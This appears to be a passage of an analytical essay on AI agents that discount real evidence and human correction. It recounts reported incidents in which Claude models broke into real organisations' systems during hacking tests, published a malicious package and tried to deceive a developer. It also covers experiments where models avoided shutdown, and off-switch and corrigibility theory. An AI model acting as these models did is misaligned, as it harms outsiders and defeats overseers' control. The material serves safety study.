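Attackers hide instructions in web pages and emails, hoping an agent will obey them, and users invent circumstances to try to talk models into breaking their rules. Developers train models to resist both. Some Gemini users have suggested that this training also makes a model doubt true but surprising information.

That is plausible but remains a conjecture. To test it, a developer could take two versions of a model that differ only in this training, show both the same genuine articles published after their training data ends, and count how often each calls them fake. Fouilhé and colleagues provide only indirect evidence, by showing that later training can change how often a model gives its stored answer. Compared with versions that had only the first stage of training, Ministral-3 Instruct models gave their stored answer 21 percentage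 points more often on average, while post-trained Qwen3 models gave it 13 points less often. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training against manipulation.

In principle, a model can resist hidden instructions without disbelieving the facts around them. If a web page reports the World Cup result and also contains an instruction to send the user's password to the site, the model can believe the result and ignore the instruction. But when the false fact is itself the attack, as with a forged invoice that gives the wrong bank account, the model has to judge whether the document is true.

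*DenialRAG* (2026), a paper on misleading models with false documents, describes a trade-off. A model that defers to documents can use facts newer than its training, while stronger models may resist false claims because they check them more against stored knowledge. But stored knowledge cannot confirm anything that happened after training. A model whose data end in 2024 has no record of who won the 2026 World Cup, so relying more on memory would make it doubt both a true report that Spain won and a false report that Brazil did.

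How suspicious a model should be also depends on where its documents come from. Let f be the share of conflicts in which the document is false and the model's memory is right, and suppose that in all the others the document is right and the memory is wrong. With the error rates that Wu and colleagues measured for Claude Opus, a 2024 model:

wrongful acceptances = 0.313 × f

wrongful rejections = 0.042 × (1 − f)

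Wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances are equally common when about 12% of conflicts involve a false document. If 1% do, as might happen with articles from reliable news agencies, wrongful rejections are about 13 times as common as wrongful acceptances. If half do, as might happen with messages from strangers, wrongful acceptances are more than seven times as common. One forged invoice can do more harm than many disbelieved news reports, so an agent that handles payments may need to be suspicious even when forgeries are rare.

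## What happens when an agent decides that its surroundings are not real?

Gemini 3 could treat real news as an invented scenario and still give the right answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake may do things to real people that it would otherwise do only in an exercise. In 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which Claude entered the computer systems of real organisations during a test of its hacking skills and treated those systems as part of the test.

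The most detailed account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic was investigating its own product, but it published the transcript of the incident it found most concerning, so outsiders can check part of the analysis.

### Four tests with a real internet connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag, from another machine. Anthropic runs them before it releases a model, without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The instructions told Claude that its surroundings were a simulation with no internet access, and did not specify which systems were off limits. But the machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests. The models therefore did not break out of the test environment,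 and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

Anthropic found three of the incidents in July, when it searched 141,006 test runs, and a fourth in August among transcripts the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The four incidents consist of seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

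Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, entered an outside company's systems after its assigned target had shut down. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and in one of those runs it deleted a user's account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

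| Model | What it usually took its target to be | What ended the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | The session ran out of time |
| Research model | A simulated target meant for other competitors | The model recognised a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | The model lost access |
| Early Opus 4.6 | A machine built for the exercise | The model used up its text allowance |

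### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 reached the real internet early in its run and soon noticed that PyPI's defences looked genuine. It wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack, and wrong. In its next step, it said it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives two of the model's reasons. Mythos 5 did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the sites it visited, although they were genuine. The systems' calendars also showed the year 2026, which was correct, but Mythos 5, like Gemini 3, took the date as a sign that its surroundings were fake.

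Once the model had decided that its surroundings were not real, it interpreted new evidence to fit that conclusion. After finding several real websites, it wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took the scanners to be scripted actors in the exercise.

To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the output of each step, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's chain of thought clearly treated about 1% of the outputs that way, labelled 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

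The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat overstates the bias, because the researchers asked the separate instances a direct question but counted only what the original run had written unprompted. But even if the model had silently taken every output in the 27% as real, the total would have reached only 28%.

The original run had also read instructions that gave it a good reason to expect a simulation, while the separate instances had not. But that reason affects the prior, and an agent can note that an output looks real while still thinking that a simulation is more likely. Suppose the model began 99% sure of a simulation, and each realistic output was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent outputs would then have raised the probability that the internet was real to 56%.

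The outputs were not independent, however, because a faithful copy of the internet would have made all of them look real. Anthropic's July account similarly notes that such exercises often include realistic details. The model should have considered how likely it was that anybody had built so complete a copy for one exercise, but it instead counted realistic details as proof of the copy's quality.

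Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, nearly 90% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to around 15% within about 200 further actions, and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. Evidence that the environment was real had been accumulating throughout, so an unbiased reader should have become less sure that it was a simulation.

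One possible cause is that the model's own statements that nothing was real filled more and more of the transcript. Ortega and colleagues show how a model can mistake its own output for evidence in this way, though nobody has tested whether that happened here. The software condensed the transcript twice during the run to save space. The share of answers that acknowledged a possible effect jumped from near zero to about 40% after the second time, as expected if this explanation is right, but it had fallen after the first.

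### Changing the evidence

Anthropic next checked whether better evidence would have changed what Mythos 5 did. The researchers used resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded transcript. They chose one point where the model was still exploring and another where it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point, they edited the latest output the model had seen to look more like it came from a real system or more like it came from a simulated one, then let the model continue for five turns.

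When the researchers added signs of reality at the second point, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions did not change significantly. It acted outside the test in about 45% of replays, whether the researchers had added signs of reality, signs of a simulation or nothing. At the earlier point, the rate was between 74% and 89% in all three conditions. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

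In its reasoning, the model noted that a target might be real. This is a weak statement, but a tester who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the evidence had persuaded the model. When the researchers added a question at the end of these replays, only 17% of the answers acknowledged that the actions might affect real people or systems, compared with 10% when nobody had edited the evidence and 3% after signs of a simulation. The samples were small enough that the difference between 17% and 10% could be chance.

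The model's behaviour changed when it saw a single unambiguous line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and was not an imitation. With this line in place, the model never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model was not rejecting all its inputs, since at least one observation could stop it. However, an agent that needs such a label will rarely get one on the real internet.

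### Reminders that fade

The researchers also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model should leave all others alone. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

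These replays show that an instruction can lose its influence on a model, but they don't show that a belief can, because the reminder did not say whether the internet was real. The design may also exaggerate how fast the influence fades. The researchers inserted the reminder into a recorded run, so the turns after it presumably showed the model carrying on as if it had never read it. A model that continues such a transcript may be imitating its own apparent decision to ignore the reminder. In a live run, it might have stopped at the first turn after the reminder, and the later turns would never have occurred.

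But a real operator faces a similar problem. In a run with more than a thousand actions, almost any instruction is followed by a long record of the model's actions.

### How the other three models went wrong

The research model took more care to check whether its surroundings were real, and ran tests when its target shut down and it found itself on the internet. The sites' security certificates matched the genuine ones, but a well-known public file was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet, and at one point suggested that the copy might carry a future date.

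Anthropic repeated the comparison between evidence in context and in isolation for this stretch of the run. A separate instance judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet. The model in the original run judged that 31% did, called 24% ambiguous and 38% a sign of simulation, and expressed no view on the rest. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5, partly because the research model was discussing the question openly, while Mythos 5 hardly discussed it. The research model reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays, so the conclusion was not a chance result.

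The research model later recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging. But when the researchers replayed the run from that moment for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of cases. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have taken about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If the same factors kept it going from one stretch to the next, it might have continued much longer. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

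The evidence mattered to this model. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, but it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. Clear evidence of the same kind during the earlier tests also kept it from attacking in every replay, but it then always started looking for other targets that might be simulated. It had no way to give up the task, and it kept looking for an interpretation that would let it continue.

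Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its reasoning plainly described the website as real and the people in its database as real users. Asked whether the company was a real business, it answered yes in 89% of cases and was otherwise unsure. But in 75% of cases it also answered that it had permission to enter the system, reasoning that the system was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. The table shows how often it still acted on the company's system after the researchers added something to the transcript. Many of these actions only read information.

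| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still acted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that their surroundings were real did not change how Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7 acted. Mythos 5 explained the evidence away, while Opus 4.7 had already accepted that its surroundings were real. A swap test that varied only this evidence would therefore give the same result for both models, and making Opus 4.7 better at recognising real systems would not fix its behaviour.

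The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it attacked machines that it took to belong to the exercise. Only about 1% of its reasoning mentioned that they might belong to somebody else. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely and finds it the least worrying of the four, mainly because the model kept trying to stop.

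### What did the models believe?

In its July account, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and an alignment failure would mean the model itself did not behave as its developers intended. On this view, the models had acted sensibly on a false belief that their instructions had given them.

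In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, acknowledging that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It concluded that the models were themselves at fault because they read evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and were too willing to risk harm for the sake of the task.

The July explanation, that the models made an honest error after a false briefing, still accounts for much of their behavior. All four started from a false statement by the people they had most reason to trust. Nearly everything a model encounters in such a test is artificial, and an unfamiliar machine is usually part of the exercise. The models never tried to hide what they were doing. Mythos 5 also gave up its original route as soon as it received a plain statement that the target was real, as an honestly mistaken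 agent would.

Training may have strengthened the expectation that surroundings are simulated. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by pointing out, correctly, that the website or program was not real. The problem resembles the one with dates, because an expectation learned mostly in simulations will mislead the model when it is put to work in settings that are mostly real.

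A false briefing explains the models' initial assumption, but not why Mythos 5 became less willing to acknowledge real effects as the evidence for them accumulated, or why it never systematically tested that assumption. Much of what it did while trying to publish the package, such as looking for money, made little sense as part of an exercise. Its answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when it was told the question was a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. It was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%), but that difference is too small to rely on.

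These results favour biased reasoning as the explanation. When asked about it, the research model admitted to at least some bias every time, and in 28% of its answers it went on to conclude that its surroundings were real. However, the question laid out the case for bias in detail, and a language model may agree with an accusation because somebody has made it. The comparison with separate instances is better evidence, because it does not depend on the model's account of itself.

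A more troubling possibility is that Mythos 5 did not much care whether its targets were real. It wrote five times that its next step would work in either case, and editing the evidence changed what it wrote far more than what it did. But all five remarks were about practical matters, and it made none of them while considering a harmful step. Complete indifference would also not explain why one unambiguous line stopped it from using its original route.

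An explanation somewhere between these may fit best. Suppose Mythos 5 goes ahead unless it thinks its target is probably real. Hints that raise its estimate of that probability from 2% to 20% would then lead it to mention the possibility without stopping, while a plain statement would raise the estimate enough to stop it. Such a model could be reporting its beliefs honestly, and it would care about harming people it was sure were real, but it would give a possible victim no weight until that victim's existence was more likely than not. Anthropic did not test for such a threshold, but could do so by asking the model for a probability in each replay and checking at what value it stops.

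Anthropic also looked for Mythos 5's beliefs in its internal activity. One method uses a second network to describe that activity in ordinary sentences. In 44 of the 234 steps (19%) in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description indicated they were real. In 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was making excuses. Another method found activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

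This is weak evidence of hidden doubt. Anthropic warns that the network that writes the descriptions can invent things. A description of a real payment page might also reflect only that the page looked real, and the model could still have sincerely believed that somebody had copied it. When a model is writing an argument for continuing, a description of its activity as building a justification may only restate the text it is writing. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive by themselves, and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

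The dispute matters in practice because the same reasoning that may have misled the model also led one of Anthropic's monitoring programs to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

### Findings from outside Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. As of early November 2026, it does not appear to have published its findings. Two other METR publications from that autumn are easy to confuse with those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a report that Anthropic wrote. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR's November study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from the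 investigation.

There is independent evidence on a fifth case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise, which it had deliberately connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to deceive a volunteer software developer into accepting malicious code. The developer refused, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm.

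AISI's first technical paper, which Willison quotes on his blog, left open how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied the question for AISI in simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

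The second finding is the strongest support so far for indifference, since it does not depend on inferring the model's beliefs from its internal activity. Its weakness, which all tests using such replicas share, is that the people in the replicas were in fact simulated, so a model that concluded this was correct, even if its reasons were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence anyway, because otherwise they could excuse any result from a model that always suspects a simulation.

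Anthropic's replays of the AISI case suggest that warnings work better before an attack starts than during it. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model started the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that real people might suffer. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. In the PyPI case, the unambiguous line worked every time on the original route, but the model had not yet committed to the plan, and the same line might have worked far less often a few hundred actions later.

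Infobae also reports that Mythos 5 described the developers it was targeting as part of the simulation but called other people in the same online conversation real. A need to justify the attack would lead an agent to make this distinction, but a false briefing would not.

Three other models attacked less often in the same replays, at rates between 0% and 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Claude models released since then also attack less often. However, the two newest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said they suspected they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

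### Why a 5% chance should have stopped it

Whatever Mythos 5 believed, its own estimates did not justify its actions. Around the time it first suspected it was on the real internet, the researchers asked it for the probability that its target was real and belonged to an outsider. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new evidence.

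When the model had admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually made its beliefs and actions consistent by changing its belief. It returned to complete certainty that the harm was not real in 56% of cases, and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

The decision should have depended on the costs as well as the probability, as it does for a robot that has to brake for a doubtful reading. Let V be the value of succeeding in a simulated exercise and H the harm of attacking a real outsider. An attack on a real outsider contributes nothing to the exercise, so at 5% going ahead is worthwhile only if:

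0.95 × V > 0.05 × H

To justify going ahead, the harm would have to be less than 19 times the value of success. At the revised estimate of 1%, the limit rises to 99 times. If a run fails, Anthropic loses one result in a test that it can repeat. A malicious package in a public registry can reach anyone who installs it, and this one reached 15 systems within an hour. It is hard to see how that harm could be less than 99 times as great, so the model should have stopped even at the lower estimate.

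The calculation applies only to actions that would do serious harm if the target were real, so models that follow it can still be tested, even though a realistic test always leaves some doubt. A model that was only 95% sure its target was not real could still take other actions. Mythos 5 could have continued to work on its assigned machines, or reported that it could not find the flag. A model may also stop more readily if it has a way to do so. When replays offered the research model this option soon after its target had shut down, it abandoned its task every time.

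The rule would have stopped Opus 4.7 too, even though it had no doubt that its surroundings were real. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% that it belonged to a real company that had agreed to take part and 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. At 25%, going ahead makes sense only if breaking into an uninvolved company is less than three times as bad as failing to find the flag.

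## What does rejecting inputs do to learning and to human correction?

The Claude models misread their evidence during one task, and the misreading ended with the run. In an agent that keeps learning, the damage can last longer, because the agent doesn't use the observations it rejects to judge later ones. Such an agent may also reject corrections from people.

### Learning only from accepted readings

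Suppose the delivery robot is learning how much its range readings normally vary. All the readings are valid and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The robot starts with the correct standard deviation and drops every reading more than k standard deviations from the mean. It then re-estimates the standard deviation from the remaining readings and repeats the process.

With k = 2, the first round drops 4.6% of the readings. Without these extremes, the remaining readings vary less, so the estimated standard deviation falls to 88% of its true value. The limits therefore move inwards, and the second round drops 7.9% and the third 10%. The process settles when the robot discards about 15% of its good readings.

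To find this point, let a be the distance from the mean to the limit, in true standard deviations. The variance of the remaining readings is:

V(a) = 1 − 2aφ(a) / (2Φ(a) − 1)

Here φ(a) is the height of the bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of readings below a. The limit stops moving when k × √V(a) = a. For k = 2 this happens at a = 1.45, where V(a) = 0.526 and 2 × √0.526 = 1.45. In a normal distribution, 14.7% of readings lie farther than this from the mean.

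A comparison with a uniform distribution, in which every value in a range is equally likely, shows when the process never settles. A uniform distribution from −a to a has a standard deviation of a/√3. A bell curve cut off at the same points has more of its readings near the middle, so its standard deviation is smaller. Therefore:

next limit < (k / √3) × current limit

If k is below √3 (about 1.73), each limit is less than k/√3 times the last, so the accepted range shrinks toward zero. If k is above √3, the range cannot shrink to zero, because a very narrow slice of a bell curve is almost flat and the next limit would be wider.

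| k | Dropped in the first round | Dropped in the long run | Final estimate, as a share of the true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.31% | 98% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 94% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 15% | 73% |
| 1.8 | 7.2% | 45% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 100% | 0% |

A limit of three standard deviations does almost no harm. With a limit of 1.5, the robot drops 13% of its readings in the first round, 27% in the second and more than 90% by the sixteenth. It loses good readings while nothing in the world changes, whereas a filter suffers gate lockout after something has moved. The robot also becomes overconfident. With a limit of two standard deviations, it ends up expecting a reading beyond its limits about once in 22 times, when one really occurs about once in seven. As with a gated filter tuned on accepted readings, the remedy is to correct each estimate for the missing extremes.

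### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

An agent can also lack evidence because it never takes the actions that would produce that evidence. If the robot wrongly believes that the north corridor has a hole in the floor, it will always take the south corridor and never discover the mistake.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved an extreme version of this for AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau based their delusion-box argument. They start with any policy that a computer could follow, however bad. They then construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but pays zero reward for ever once it deviates. Rewards range from 0 to 1. For any small number ε, they can choose the prior so that:

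weight on the punishing world = 1 / (1 + ε)

value of deviating ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure it will be punished for deviating from the policy, so it values any deviation at less than 0.01. It therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn an average reward above 0.01, even if another policy would earn 0.9.

While the agent obeys, the punishing world and the normal one predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their relative probability. The agent follows Cromwell's rule, because it gives every computable world some probability, and it accepts every observation it receives. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it avoids.

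Game theorists describe a similar situation as a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Each player acts in the best way given their beliefs, and nothing that happens during play contradicts those beliefs, but beliefs about moves that nobody makes can still be false. Suppose a robot expects a night guard to switch it off if it enters the lobby, so it goes round the building every night. The guard would have let it through, but the robot never learns this because it never enters the lobby.

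The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. A robot that gave the north corridor a 1% probability of being safe, and picked a hypothesis once a day, would have an even chance of trying the corridor within 69 days, but it would fall in if there really were a hole.

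Someone who has walked down the corridor could tell the robot that it is safe, which would be a much less risky way to learn than going in. Even this would fail with the dogmatic prior, because the robot would expect to hear the same reassurance in the punishing world.

### When a network can no longer change

Some learners receive the right data and still fail to learn from them. Training changes each of a neural network's parameters, or weights, by a simple rule:

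new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A weight's gradient measures how much a small change in that weight would change the network's error. In a common type of network, a unit can end up outputting zero for every training example. The gradients of the weights leading into it are then zero, so further examples of the same kind don't change those weights, however large the error.

Loss of plasticity is a general decline in a network's ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) cites work by Dohare and colleagues (2024) on how deep networks lose this ability as they keep learning. One proposed remedy is to reset parts of the network, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) compared resetting single weights with resetting whole units.

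More data of the same kind would not help a network that has lost plasticity, whereas a robot that avoids the north corridor needs only one accurate observation of it. Loss of plasticity cannot explain why a language-model agent overlooks something, because the agent's parameters do not change during a task. It could matter later if the developers try to correct the fault through further training.

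### The off switch as a source of information

When a person tells an agent to stop, the agent can reject that instruction like any other observation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would want to heed it. In the game, a robot's only aim is to benefit a human, but it does not know exactly how valuable its plan is to that human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

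*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Not booking is worth 0.

book at once: average value = 10

ask first: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Alice approves a booking if its value to her is positive, which has a 60% probability, and the average value of the bookings she approves is 30. Asking her is better by 8 units than booking without asking, because it avoids the bookings she would have disliked. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem on free information, since her answer shows whether the plan is good.

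Asking helps less when Rob is more confident. If Rob thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. So far Alice has never made a mistake, but Neth points out that Rob might mishear her. Suppose Rob receives the wrong answer with probability q, whether Alice meant yes or no. Then:

value of asking = (1 − q) × 0.9 × 45 − q × 0.1 × 5 = 40.5 − 41q

The confident Rob should ask only if q is below about 1.2%. With the original, wider range of values, Rob should ask if q is below about 31%. If Rob is certain that the plan is good, any chance of a wrong "no" makes asking worse.

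Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot that treats the human's choice of whether to switch it off as random. Such a robot never gains by waiting for that choice, because being switched off would give it no evidence about whether its plan was bad.

Making the robot less certain would encourage it to ask, but in simulations Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when humans reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty.

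### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

A rational human can still give a poor answer because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

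| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though it shares the human's goals and the human makes no reasoning errors.

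The assistant could instead report which code it has. The human would then run only code that suits the system, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could always defer. But Garber and colleagues also prove that a limited communication channel can lead the assistant to defer less often, because some messages make that worthwhile. Giving the human more information can have the same effect.

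### When disobedience helps

A robot that always obeys carries out every mistaken order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders and then does what it estimates to be best. If its model is correct, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better whenever the person makes mistakes that it can correct by disobeying.

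Suppose a person always prefers the same one of two routes but names the wrong one in 20% of orders. After nine orders for route A and one for route B, the odds that the person prefers A are:

(0.8 / 0.2)⁸ = 65,536 to 1

The robot should take route A despite the latest order to take route B. But suppose the person chose B because route A had just flooded, and the robot's model doesn't account for flooding. The robot will mistake the only order that contained new information for a slip of the tongue and ignore it.

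In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave robots too few or too many features for representing a person's preferences. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. The researchers recommend erring on the side of obedience for now, and propose that a robot obey its first few orders while it checks how well its model of the person's preferences accounts for them. If the model does poorly, the robot should keep obeying.

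How bad a mistake would be also matters here. If a person's stop orders are only as reliable as the laser's short readings, any given order is probably a mistake, but the corridor robot should still obey it for the same reason it brakes at a short reading.

Deference can cause collisions when the order is to go on. If the laser reports an obstacle and an operator who is right 99% of the time replies that the corridor is clear, the chance of an obstacle falls back to 1 in 10,000, so the robot should drive on. But for every 100 real obstacles that the laser detects, the operator will wrongly report one as clear, and the robot will drive into it.

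### A wrong model of what people want

The argument for deference assumes that the robot correctly understands how an order bears on its goals. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer's mistake makes this assumption false. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot learns a human's goals from the human's behaviour. The off-switch game is based on this framework.

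In Carey's example, a cautious action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ, but the robot has to infer it. In 10% of cases, a sign error in its software makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it chooses that action whatever the human recommends.

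A shutdown option does not help. The faulty robot thinks that carrying on is better than shutting down for either value of θ, so it concludes that no sensible human would tell it to stop. If told to stop, it attributes the order to human error, which its model allows for, and carries on. The combination of a faulty robot and θ = 1 occurs in 5% of cases and loses the human 50 units each time, or 2.5 units on average. Since the human can never gain more than 2 units from the game, they can expect a loss whatever orders they give.

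If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can recommend the cautious action and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This earns 1 unit when the robot works and nothing when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where people can stop it if it can find a way around. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the software is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module.

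*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a dispute over whether ignoring some shutdown commands is a benefit, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a flaw, as Carey argues. Both can be right, because disobedience helps when the robot's model is good and the human's order is bad, but people most need an off switch when the model is bad. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should under four conditions. These include that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the human has observed, neither of which is easy to guarantee in practice.

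The literature review also describes agents that act as if they will never be shut down. Their designers give them this false belief so that they have no reason to guard against the off switch. Ignoring the possibility of shutdown makes these agents easier to control, but the switch must then work without their cooperation.

### Do current models treat shutdown requests as evidence?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that some well-known theorems about agents resisting shutdown leave out what the agent learns from the request. A person who urgently asks an agent to stop gives it a reason to think that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about human welfare should become more willing to stop. Thorstad accepts that this would fail if the agent were badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, but he thinks that those who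 expect resistance need to argue that agents will be like this. Carey's sign error is an example of how such confusion could arise.

In the most comprehensive experiment that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models saw a notice that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

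A team at Google DeepMind later tried clearer instructions on three leading models. The models stopped resisting when the team told them that complying meant continuing to request problems, and also when it told them that the shutdown was meant to replace them with a more capable system. They had probably taken the original notice as an obstacle to their assigned task rather than as a sign of what anyone wanted. Thorstad adds that continuing with the maths problems would have done no significant harm, so the experiment is weak evidence about emergencies.

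The 2026 incidents caused real harm. In replays of them, Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed an operator's message forbidding access, but Mythos 5 rarely stopped because of evidence alone once it had started its attack.

### Safety defined as responsiveness to evidence

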